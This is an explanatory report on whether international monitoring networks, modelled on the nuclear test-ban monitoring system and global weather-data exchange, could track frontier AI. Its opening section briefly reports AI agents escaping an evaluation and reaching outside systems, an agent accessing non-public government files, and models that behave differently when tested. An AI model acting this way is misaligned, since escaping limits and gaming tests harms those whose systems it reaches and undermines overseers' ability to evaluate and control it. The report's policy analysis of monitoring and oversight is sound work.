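# International shared measurement networks for monitoring frontier AI systems

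## What a shared measurement network is and what it could measure in AI

In a shared measurement network, several states or institutions measure the same thing by agreed methods and pool the results. Weather services, influenza laboratories and national standards institutes have run these networks for decades. In 2026 governments began to discuss seriously whether such a network could cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

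One example of a shared measurement network is the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the CTBTO runs to detect nuclear explosions. At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations picked up a tremor in North Korea and their readings went to the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. Member states could see the data at once and had a first automatic analysis about an hour later, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). The early magnitude estimate of 5.8 later rose to 6.1. By 5 September, human analysts had worked through signals from 131 seismic stations, narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres around North Korea's test site, and concluded that the event looked like a man-made explosion. They could not say that it was nuclear, because only airborne radioactivity would show that, and no station ever detected any from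 this test. Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement.

North Korea had not signed the treaty and had given nobody permission to take measurements, but the signal still travelled through rock across its border. Training an AI model produces very little that other countries could detect without permission, which is much of the reason this network is hard to copy for AI.

The test-ban network has five parts: measuring sites, common standards, host governments, local operators and a data centre. Any other shared measurement network needs some version of each. The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) puts the complete network at 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Common standards ensure that a reading in Turkey can be compared with one in Canada. National governments host the stations, but each station must pass a technical certification, and a local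 institution then runs it under contract, as Boğaziçi University in Istanbul describes. The data centre receives the readings and checks their digital signatures to confirm that nobody tampered with them on the way.

The fourth part is shared analysis. Computers in Vienna search each station's record for signals, then match signals from different stations that belong to the same event. No country could do this matching with its own stations alone. Lists of events go out after one, four and six hours, and a bulletin reviewed by analysts follows within two days. The last part is a set of rules on who pays and who sees what. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, every signatory has a right to all the raw data and bulletins. *The CTBTO International Data Centre (IDC)* adds that states receive the standard products free. Countries short of seismologists can get training and a ready-made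 software package, so small states also benefit from signing.

The test-ban network's stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when the system was only 60% operational, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The treaty has still not entered into force. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks to the network as a model for coordinating solar geoengineering, cautions that good measurement may not lead to a binding agreement.

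Governments took up the question for AI largely because of events in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that such a local failure could spread across national borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Governments were already discussing the topic by then. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that, within about six weeks, the G7 met with AI executives at Évian and all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September,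 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, among other things. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, cited the summer's incidents when she pressed for an international agreement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

### Monitoring, verification and evaluation

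Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of an activity, whether or not any rule applies to it. One example would be a quarterly count of the AI chips running in each country and the electricity they use, which could be useful even if no one had made any commitments.

Verification means checking whether a party's claim is true or whether the party is keeping an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes one possible scheme. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the machines would confirm the notification before switching them on. Verification requires a definite claim, so *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable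 claims. For example, an inspector could check "No run at this site exceeded a stated amount of computation between March and June", but not "We train responsibly". A looser kind of verification is already under way in the United States, where six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies choose the auditors themselves, which is unlikely to satisfy a rival state.

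An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released them with stronger safeguards.

One measurement can serve more than one of these purposes. An evaluation that testers repeat on every new model becomes a form of monitoring, and it is also verification if they use it to check a company's published risk rating.

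### What there is to measure

Training a frontier model takes chips, electric power and compute. Chip makers know what they sold, data-centre operators know what they installed and how much power it draws, and the developer knows how much compute went into a particular model. Outsiders can see some of this without asking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that large clusters of hardware are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which people can copy at no cost, and that few companies are involved, with TSMC alone making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A developer can also rent capacity in another country.

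Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For ordinary language models there is a convenient approximation, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The training procedure then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and for models that use only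 a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters used.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 chips need 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. Companies often don't disclose N and D, but an outsider can try to estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The estimate will be rough because the outsider has to guess how hard the chips were working and on what.

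Compute is only a proxy for capability, because models trained with similar amounts of it can perform differently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two DeepMind models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla did better on almost every task tested, and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam-style benchmark. Someone who measured only compute would have missed this difference.

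Better methods also let later developers reach the same capability with less computation, and C = 6ND does not count the computation a finished model uses to work through a hard problem. Meanwhile, the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase. Any fixed threshold in FLOP will therefore soon cover either too many models or the wrong ones.

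**Capabilities.** The developer holds the first and fullest test results. Some AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have their own results where a company has granted pre-release access. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can independently test the released version, but those results come late. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the 2026 agent incidents it covers all occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers. It adds that the risk depended on the credentials, tools and network access the agents had, and an outsider testing the bare model would learn little about those.

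The International AI Safety Report found that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which is a problem for capability tests. Seismology does not have this problem, because an explosion is the same size whether or not a station is recording it. Looking inside the model does not yet solve it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques too weak to verify a system's inner workings to another party.

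**Use after release.** Outsiders can measure how many people use AI through methods such as surveys. The International AI Safety Report counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems and estimates adoption below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Outsiders mostly cannot see what people do with the systems or what agents do on their behalf. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from open sources, cloud companies and companies that sell access to models have the richest signals. These firms see odd patterns but have no mandate to investigate them, and the independent monitors who do have a mandate lack the data. As a modest first step, the study suggests finding out whether the internet traffic records that British law already requires providers to keep for a year could reveal AI activity in anonymous, aggregate form,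 which is untested. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download, users can run the model on their own machines, so no single company holds a record of what they do.

**Incidents.** A serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused major harm or acted outside its authorised limits. The developer has logs of what the system did. If the system reached somebody else's computers, the victim also has evidence and can publish it without the developer's consent. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Outsiders have no such evidence of a near miss that stays inside one company. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean more incidents or just more reporting.

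### Three difficulties

Results have to be comparable before anyone can usefully pool them. Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or supplied better tools. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September 2026 and named comparable testing methods as a place to start, Biometric Update reports. Nobody has yet settled whether one country would accept an evaluation carried out in another. Signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration of November 2026, said they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A standard format makes results easier to read side by side but doesn't remove differences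 in how the testers got them.

The network also has to protect secrets. Even the location of a data centre or the amount of compute in it can reveal strategic information, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls a "transparency-security tradeoff". Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train a model to pass. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, is a partial remedy. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, both inspect the code that will run the test on the model, and each learns only the final result. The Board doubts that this would be secure against every state's capabilities. Expert estimates for building stronger protections into the hardware itself range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

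Each member also needs a reason to stay. The test-ban network gives every signatory the full data, including many that could never have collected it themselves. In AI, companies in the United States and China hold most of the data, and neither government signed the Call for Control or the Paris call. Google and Meta also stayed out of the Paris call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, though OpenAI and Anthropic joined. States without large AI developers have a clear reason to take part, because they are bringing these systems into public services with no say in how companies build them, but they have few measurements of their own to offer in return. Funding is another weak point. *Signals in the Noise* finds that the organisations best placed to do independent monitoring rely on short-term grants and depend on the companies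 they are meant to watch. Its top recommendation is multi-year funding from outside the industry.

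## How weather services came to exchange observations worldwide

Weather moves across borders, so a country needs today's measurements from its neighbours to forecast tomorrow's weather, and measurements from most of the planet to forecast next week's. Meteorologists therefore had a reason to cooperate long before their governments took much interest. In 1873 the heads of national weather services founded the International Meteorological Organization to agree on instruments, observing hours and codes. The organization was not based on a treaty, so it could only make recommendations. In both world wars governments treated weather reports as military secrets, and much of the exchange stopped.

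After the Second World War, states formalized the arrangement by treaty, creating the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in 1950. The WMO took over the older body's work a year later and became a UN agency. It now has 193 member states and territories. Its convention commits them to help set up observing networks and to promote the exchange of the networks' measurements.

The modern system dates from 1963, when WMO's congress, the meeting of all its members, approved the World Weather Watch. Satellites had just begun to photograph clouds, and computers could turn large numbers of observations into a usable forecast. President Kennedy had proposed international cooperation on weather prediction at the UN in 1961. The World Weather Watch joined the national observing stations, a shared telecommunication system and a set of forecasting centres into one service. The three world centres were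 in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.

### From a balloon to a forecast

Weather services across the world release balloons around midnight and noon Greenwich time, whatever the local hour. Each balloon carries a radiosonde, a small instrument pack that radios back temperature, humidity and pressure up to about 35 kilometres. The services work out the wind from the balloon's drift. Ground stations also report at fixed hours.

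The station then puts its readings into a common code. In SYNOP, the older code for surface stations, the group 10153 means an air temperature of 15.3 °C. The first digit marks the group as temperature, the second shows that the value is zero or above, and the last three give the temperature in tenths of a degree. A forecaster in Nairobi can therefore read a report from Norway without knowing Norwegian. Newer binary formats also use shared codes but carry more detail. The national centre collects the reports and sends them over the Global Telecommunication System, a network linking weather services, through regional hubs to the forecasting centres.

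A forecasting centre does not start from the observations alone, because they leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. It starts from its own previous forecast for the same moment and corrects it wherever a measurement has arrived. For a single temperature the correction is:

A = F + K(O − F), with K = f² / (f² + o²)

Here F is the earlier forecast, O is the observation and A is the corrected value. The typical error of the forecast is f and that of the observation is o. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and that neither the forecast nor the observation is systematically too warm or too cold. In an invented example, the forecast is 12 °C, a balloon measures 15 °C, and the balloon's typical error is 1 degree. The forecast might have a typical error of 2 degrees over an empty stretch of ocean. Then K = 0.8, the centre moves its value to 14.4 °C, and the typical error falls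 from 2 degrees to 0.9. Over a region full of stations, the forecast's typical error might be only 0.5 degrees. Then K = 0.2, and the same balloon cuts the error only from 0.50 to 0.45. Real systems do this for millions of values at once, with errors that depend on each other, but a measurement still helps most where there are few others.

In return, the contributing country receives everyone else's observations and the finished forecasts. WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*, which its congress adopted in 1995, lists what members must exchange free of charge. The list includes six-hourly reports from basic surface stations, all available balloon, ship and aircraft reports, the products of the world and regional centres, and severe weather warnings. A country with a handful of stations and no supercomputer gets global forecasts it couldn't produce itself. Even the richest country can't forecast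 well from its own stations alone. In AI this second incentive is much weaker, since a company can test its own model without anyone else's data.

### Exchange during the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union planned the World Weather Watch together. In June 1962, a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, their negotiators agreed to exchange weather satellite data over a dedicated line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1964.

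The exchange held when so much else did not, probably mainly because the data were useful and the alternatives were poor. Storms reach North America from across the Pacific and Russia from across the Atlantic, so each side needed reports from places where the other or its allies ran the stations. The exchange also required few political concessions from either government. Each national service ran its own stations and sent its own readings, without foreign inspectors. A world centre in Moscow gave the Soviet Union equal standing with the United States. False reports would also have been hard to keep up, because a forecasting centre compares every reading with its forecast and with nearby stations. Membership still had gaps, and the People's Republic of China took its seat in WMO only in 1972.

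### The dispute over commercial data

The more serious threat to free exchange was commercial. By the early 1990s several governments, mostly in Europe, wanted their weather services to earn part of their own income. But the United States gave weather data to anyone, including observations it had received from other countries. A private company could, for example, obtain French observations in Washington and use them to sell forecasts in France, competing with the service that had paid for the stations. If services had responded by withholding their data, everyone's forecasts would have got worse.

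Resolution 40 settled this by dividing the data into essential and additional data. Members "shall" provide essential data, which are needed to protect life and property and to forecast the weather, free and without conditions. These data should describe the atmosphere at least on a scale of about 200 kilometres every six to twelve hours. Members "should" also provide additional data, but they may restrict its re-export for commercial purposes. Researchers and teachers get both kinds free for non-commercial work. Providers of free data may charge for copying and delivery, but not for the data themselves.

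The drafters then had to decide whether restrictions on data would also apply to forecasts made with that data. Weather services may export the output of global models regardless of the conditions on the inputs. They may sell the output of regional models abroad unless an affected member objects. If a buyer could easily extract the original data from a product, the product carries the original restriction. If a country ignores a service's conditions, the service may withhold additional data from it, but not essential data. An AI network would likewise have to decide whether to restrict summaries that testers derive from a company's confidential results.

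In October 2021 WMO's members replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy for weather, climate, water, oceans and several other fields. WMO (2021) kept the two tiers but renamed them. Members "shall" exchange core data and "should" exchange recommended data, and they may place conditions on the recommended data. The policy takes account of the growing number of private companies that make observations. It also leaves governments the right to choose how much they share, but warns that exchange cannot last without reciprocity.

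The policy is firmer than that suggests. In answers to members' questions, WMO (2023) explained that the specific duties to exchange core data are in its technical regulations. Congress can update the list of data there as needs change, without changing the principle. This arrangement would suit AI, because fixed compute thresholds go out of date quickly.

### Paying for stations in poor countries

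A duty to share data has little effect in a country that has no working stations. In 2019 WMO's congress began designing the Global Basic Observing Network, a minimum set of observations that every member must make and exchange. Broadly, it requires a surface station every 200 kilometres that reports hourly and a balloon station every 500 kilometres that launches twice a day. In 2021 congress approved the network, a fund to help pay for it, and the new data policy, as Meteorological Technology International's *WMO Congress approves three initiatives to strengthen its data exchange policy* reported.

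The Systematic Observations Financing Facility, the fund the congress approved in 2021, began work in July 2022. According to its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required balloon stations in the least developed countries and small island states report to the standard. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, the fund counts only seven surface stations that report at all.

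SOFF first pays an experienced weather service to work out what a country lacks. Twenty services do this work, including unlikely partners such as those of China and Norway, which both advise Bangladesh. A development bank or UN agency then manages a grant to build or repair stations, train staff and connect the data to WMO's systems. By April 2026, 61 countries had received help with the planning and 23 had investment grants, worth USD 126 million in total. Three more had joined them by July, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026).

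The obstacles are often practical. In the Solomon Islands, crews have to clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War before anyone can build. Madagascar's weather service lacked the electricity to receive data and make forecasts until SOFF supported a solar-powered centre. In Mozambique, a planned site turned out to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building. Rwanda, however, has already gone from one station that met the standard to four, and now sends their readings abroad every hour.

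Funding limits how fast this can go. By April 2026, twelve donors had pledged USD 152.5 million, led by Norway with 29 million, and SOFF had approved about USD 135 million for planning and investment. More than 100 countries have asked for help, and SOFF wants another USD 150 million by 2027. In February 2025 it put off requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia because it lacked the funds, and approved them only a year later. In one Pacific project, USD 11.1 million supports nine new surface stations and two balloon stations.

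SOFF is therefore trying to borrow against future donations by selling a bond to investors. It would spend the proceeds on stations immediately and tie donors' contributions to independently verified results. It seeks USD 200 million by the end of 2026 to bring 30 countries up to the standard, IISD reports. WMO opened a separate appeal in May 2026 for at least USD 100 million over five years to support the wider forecasting system, according to WAM's *WMO seeks to mobilise $100 mn* (2026). Both efforts depend on voluntary contributions, although the observations are compulsory.

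### What forecasts lose when observations disappear

Forecasters can test the value of an observation by running the same model twice for the same period, once with the observation and once without it, and comparing both forecasts with what happened. This is more reliable than watching whether forecasts get worse over time, mainly because some months are much harder to forecast than others.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the leading global models, ran experiments for SOFF on the opposite case, in which poor countries gain stations. In Africa, the extra surface and balloon observations made forecast errors over 30% smaller, while for Pacific islands the improvement was 20% at most. A balloon over the Pacific improved forecasts far more than one over Europe, as expected from the arithmetic above. I would treat the percentages as upper figures for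 now, because SOFF gives them only as "more than" and "up to", reports them without the experimental design, and uses them to raise money. SOFF's steering committee has asked for further work on forecasts one to five days ahead and on tropical cyclones.

Airliners report temperature and wind as they fly, so when most of them stopped flying in 2020 because of the pandemic, researchers could study how losing those data affected forecasts. The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts* describes the results as mixed. Some studies found no effect above the usual noise in forecast errors, and others found that forecasts got worse in some regions. Finding no effect doesn't show that aircraft data are worthless, because satellites and other instruments take some of the same measurements, and a modest loss of accuracy is easy to miss when the weather varies so much.

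The American cuts to balloon launches raise the same difficulty. The US National Weather Service lost about 600 people, or 15% of its staff, in 2025, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. By late March it had announced cuts to launches at 11 sites, about one in nine. Launches stopped altogether at Omaha, Rapid City and Kotzebue in Alaska, and fell from two a day to one at six other sites. ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* reports that from 2021 to 2024, regularly reporting stations together missed only about one launch a day on average.

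Some gaps have causes other than staffing. Weather balloon launches in Tucson stopped after 25 January 2026, and the local weather service office blamed a global helium shortage. The Arizona Daily Star's *Global helium crisis sucks air out of Tucson weather balloon flights* reports that NOAA, the service's parent agency, later said a supplier could not safely deliver the gas to the roof.

The strongest case that the cuts caused harm comes from Alaska. In October 2025 forecast models misjudged a storm that displaced more than 1,000 people, after over half of the area's scheduled balloon launches had failed in the preceding days. Rick Thoman, a climate specialist who spent three decades at the weather service, called it "inconceivable" that the missing data had made no difference, according to The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge*. He may well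 be right, but his claim can't be tested because the readings were never taken. In April 2026 some observers blamed missing launches for the service's failure to predict tornadoes in Kansas, but NOAA denied it. As of July no one had measured a decline in forecast quality that they could trace to the cuts, according to The Korea Times' *Your weather app could soon develop blind spots* (2026), an opinion column otherwise critical of the cuts.

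By then, stations across much of the central and western United States were often skipping the morning launch that WMO standards require. Members of Congress protested in a letter to NOAA (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). The service resumed its normal morning launches in early November 2026, according to *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (Gerard, 2026).

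## How the network that detects nuclear tests was built and kept running

Unlike weather readings, nuclear tests are often something governments want to hide. For decades, governments argued about how well outsiders could detect a test and whether inspectors would have to visit the site. Meanwhile, scientists designed and tried out most of the network years before a treaty existed.

### The dispute over inspections

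On 19 September 1957 the United States set off a nuclear device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT, and no radioactive material escaped. A state could now test without releasing the fallout that others had used to detect earlier tests.

The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the tremor had travelled at most 400 kilometres, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists objected, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who worked on the later trials. The second figure was also doubtful, because it rested on a recording from an instrument in Alaska that had picked up many signals of similar size that day.

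In July 1958 a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to study whether states could detect violations of a test ban. The delegates largely agreed that states could detect explosions in the air or the sea from sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion would produce only seismic waves. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with about ten seismic sensors. This system would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

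No one built the posts, and by early 1963 the argument had narrowed to the number of inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the full ban. The treaty they signed that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

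Critics of a complete ban also objected, with good reason, that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. How well this works depends on the rock, the size of the cavity and whether anything leaks out. Opponents of the ban assumed that cheating this way would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be, and seismology alone could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

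### Technical trials before the treaty

By 1969 the detection problem looked more manageable. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, concluded that a network could detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more anywhere. It would detect explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons in most regions, but smaller ones would be difficult to detect. They thought 50 to 100 good stations would be enough.

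But the experts still met only occasionally. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Several governments supported the idea, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

The group included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and other countries such as India and Sweden. A Chinese expert had joined by 1986. Its task was to work out which stations, communication links and data centres a monitoring system would need. The group did not have to decide whether states should stop testing, which probably made it easier for governments to take part.

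The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was mainly the full recording, which a station would send only on request. The split was necessary in the 1970s because the telex links carried about 80 bits per second. National centres sent their Level I reports over the WMO's telecommunication system, which also carried weather observations.

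The first large trial, GSETT-1 in 1984, used only Level I data. In 1987 the group agreed to try full recordings too, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament. The second trial, GSETT-2, took place in 1991, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. For the third trial, GSETT-3, which began in January 1995, the group replaced these equal centres with a single one in Arlington.

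More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff to GSETT-3. The Arlington centre collected data from over 200 facilities, and its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, mostly natural earthquakes. Earthquake researchers used the bulletins to improve their own catalogues. The handover to Vienna took place on 20 February 2000, according to North and Stead, who worked at the organisation that hosted the centre. Vienna received the software in stages until early 2002, and many of the scientists went on to work for the new network.

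Negotiators could therefore draw on a running prototype when they drafted the treaty. Ringdal (1996) credited the group with much of seismic monitoring's lead over the other techniques. Daley takes this history as evidence that joint technical testing for AI could also come before political agreement, though he adds that two decades would be too long for AI.

The political agreement was harder to get. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without reaching consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by a vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. But the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The 44 are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear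 power or research reactors.

### What the stations measure

The network, formally called the International Monitoring System, will have 337 facilities when complete, including laboratories. The figures below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Technique | Planned stations | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
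| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Seismic stations record waves in rock. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different mixtures of waves. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea, where it can travel thousands of kilometres, so eleven stations are enough to cover the world's oceans. Infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear.

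Radionuclide stations test the air for radioactivity that would prove an explosion was nuclear. All of them collect particles on filters, and 40 will also detect radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out of an underground test. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release radioactive xenon, so analysts need to know the normal background level before they can spot something unusual. The CTBTO has been measuring that background with mobile detectors, including three in Japan in 2025.

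To be certified, a station must meet technical specifications and performance requirements, and the CTBTO checks it again after any major equipment change. Operators calibrate most types of station once a year. The laboratories, which analyse samples from the radionuclide stations, take an annual proficiency test. The CTBTO also works with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to tie its instruments to common units.

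Host countries run the auxiliary seismic stations at their own expense, but the CTBTO pays for sending the data to Vienna and for the equipment that authenticates them. A host can therefore stop sending data, but would find it much harder to alter them unnoticed.

### Who decides what an event was

Primary seismic stations send data continuously to the data centre in Vienna, while auxiliary stations send selected stretches on request. In 2024 the centre received about 88% of the data due from certified primary seismic stations and 98% of the data due from infrasound stations, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

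Computers have always made the first pass through these data. In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed to let a machine-learning program called NET-VISA produce the list of possible events that analysts start from. The group's waveform experts had first reviewed six presentations on the change. Member states therefore have a say in how the centre analyses the data, as well as access to the results.

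The CTBTO then leaves the final judgement to its member states, as it did after the 2017 test. This means the organisation doesn't have to accuse its own members, and governments can combine the shared data with intelligence they would never give to an international body.

Some governments cannot assess the network's data for themselves. By mid-2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to the data, but 34 signatories had no access. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or reopen national data centres, and it has trained more than 12,700 station operators and data-centre staff since 1999.

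Seismic data may leave doubts that only a site visit can resolve, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO can only rehearse them. In November 2026 it brought about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate a fictional test, Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports. This was only the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka was due to host the 2026 exercise but withdrew in February 2025. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a similar combination of constant remote monitoring and site visits for AI.

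### Estimating the size of a test

A government that has located a test will also want to know how powerful it was. Seismologists estimate this from body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they calculate from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. A common approximation for explosions in hard rock, based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, is:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for it gives:

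Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75)

The CTBTO measured 4.08 for North Korea's first test in October 2006 and 6.07 for its sixth in September 2017. The yields are then:

2006: Y = 10^((4.08 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10^(−0.49) ≈ 0.3 kilotons

2017: Y = 10^((6.07 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10^(2.16) ≈ 145 kilotons

These yield estimates are less precise than they look, because the constant 4.45 depends on the rock. Hot or fractured rock absorbs more of the wave, so distant stations record a smaller magnitude for the same explosion. If the rock around and beneath the North Korean site weakened every signal by 0.3 magnitude units compared with Kazakhstan, the constant would fall to 4.15. Both estimates would then be multiplied by 2.5, rising to 0.8 kilotons for 2006 and about 360 for 2017.

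The same problem caused a political dispute in the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974. Some of the American estimates relied on experience from Nevada, where the deep rock is hotter and absorbs more of the signal than in Kazakhstan, so they overstated the size of the Soviet tests.

The ratio between the two North Korean tests is more reliable. It is about 450 whichever constant is right, because both explosions took place at the same site and the effect of the local rock largely cancels out. The ratio still depends on the depth of each explosion and the exact slope of the formula.

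The network has also become better at locating tests. In 2006, the CTBTO used signals from 22 stations but could only narrow the location of North Korea's first test to an area of 880 square kilometres. The area for the 2017 test was about an eighth of that, partly because the network had more stations and partly because the explosion was much larger.

### Running a network without a treaty in force

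The treaty that would formally establish the CTBTO has not taken effect. Signatories worked around this by creating a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. The commission's official job is to have the system ready when the treaty enters into force. In practice, this includes running the stations and distributing the data, which is known as provisional operation. All signatories belong to the commission, whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

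The members also pay for it through compulsory contributions. The budget was USD 139.3 million in 2025, and the members set the same figure for 2026, without an increase for inflation. From 1997 to 2025, the organisation's budgets totalled about USD 3.1 billion, of which roughly 80% went to verification.

Some members pay late or not at all. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from roughly 94% a year earlier. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states that had paid in full, including Russia, China, Egypt and Israel, and 20 that had paid in part, including the United States. The other 63 signatories are on neither list.

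The United States, which was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, lost its vote in the organisation in 2007 after running up USD 38 million in unpaid contributions, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna feared that other countries would follow its example. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, complains that Washington pays twice, because the Defense Department also spends millions of dollars a year on the American stations. Its proposal would keep the stations running but have the CTBTO cover most of that cost.

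Much of the equipment is ageing, so a flat budget is a problem. The CTBTO has kept many instruments running past their planned lifetimes and worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025. That year members also gave up their claim to USD 12.4 million of an earlier surplus, and most of that money went to maintaining stations. The EU warned through its diplomatic service, EEAS, that the flat budget could hold back the organisation's plans, and urged every signatory to pay its arrears.

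Poorer countries often can't afford to maintain their auxiliary stations, and weather stations have the same problem. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped with donations, and two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025. Spare parts can also get stuck in customs, and only 50 of the 89 host states have signed agreements that exempt equipment from taxes and duties.

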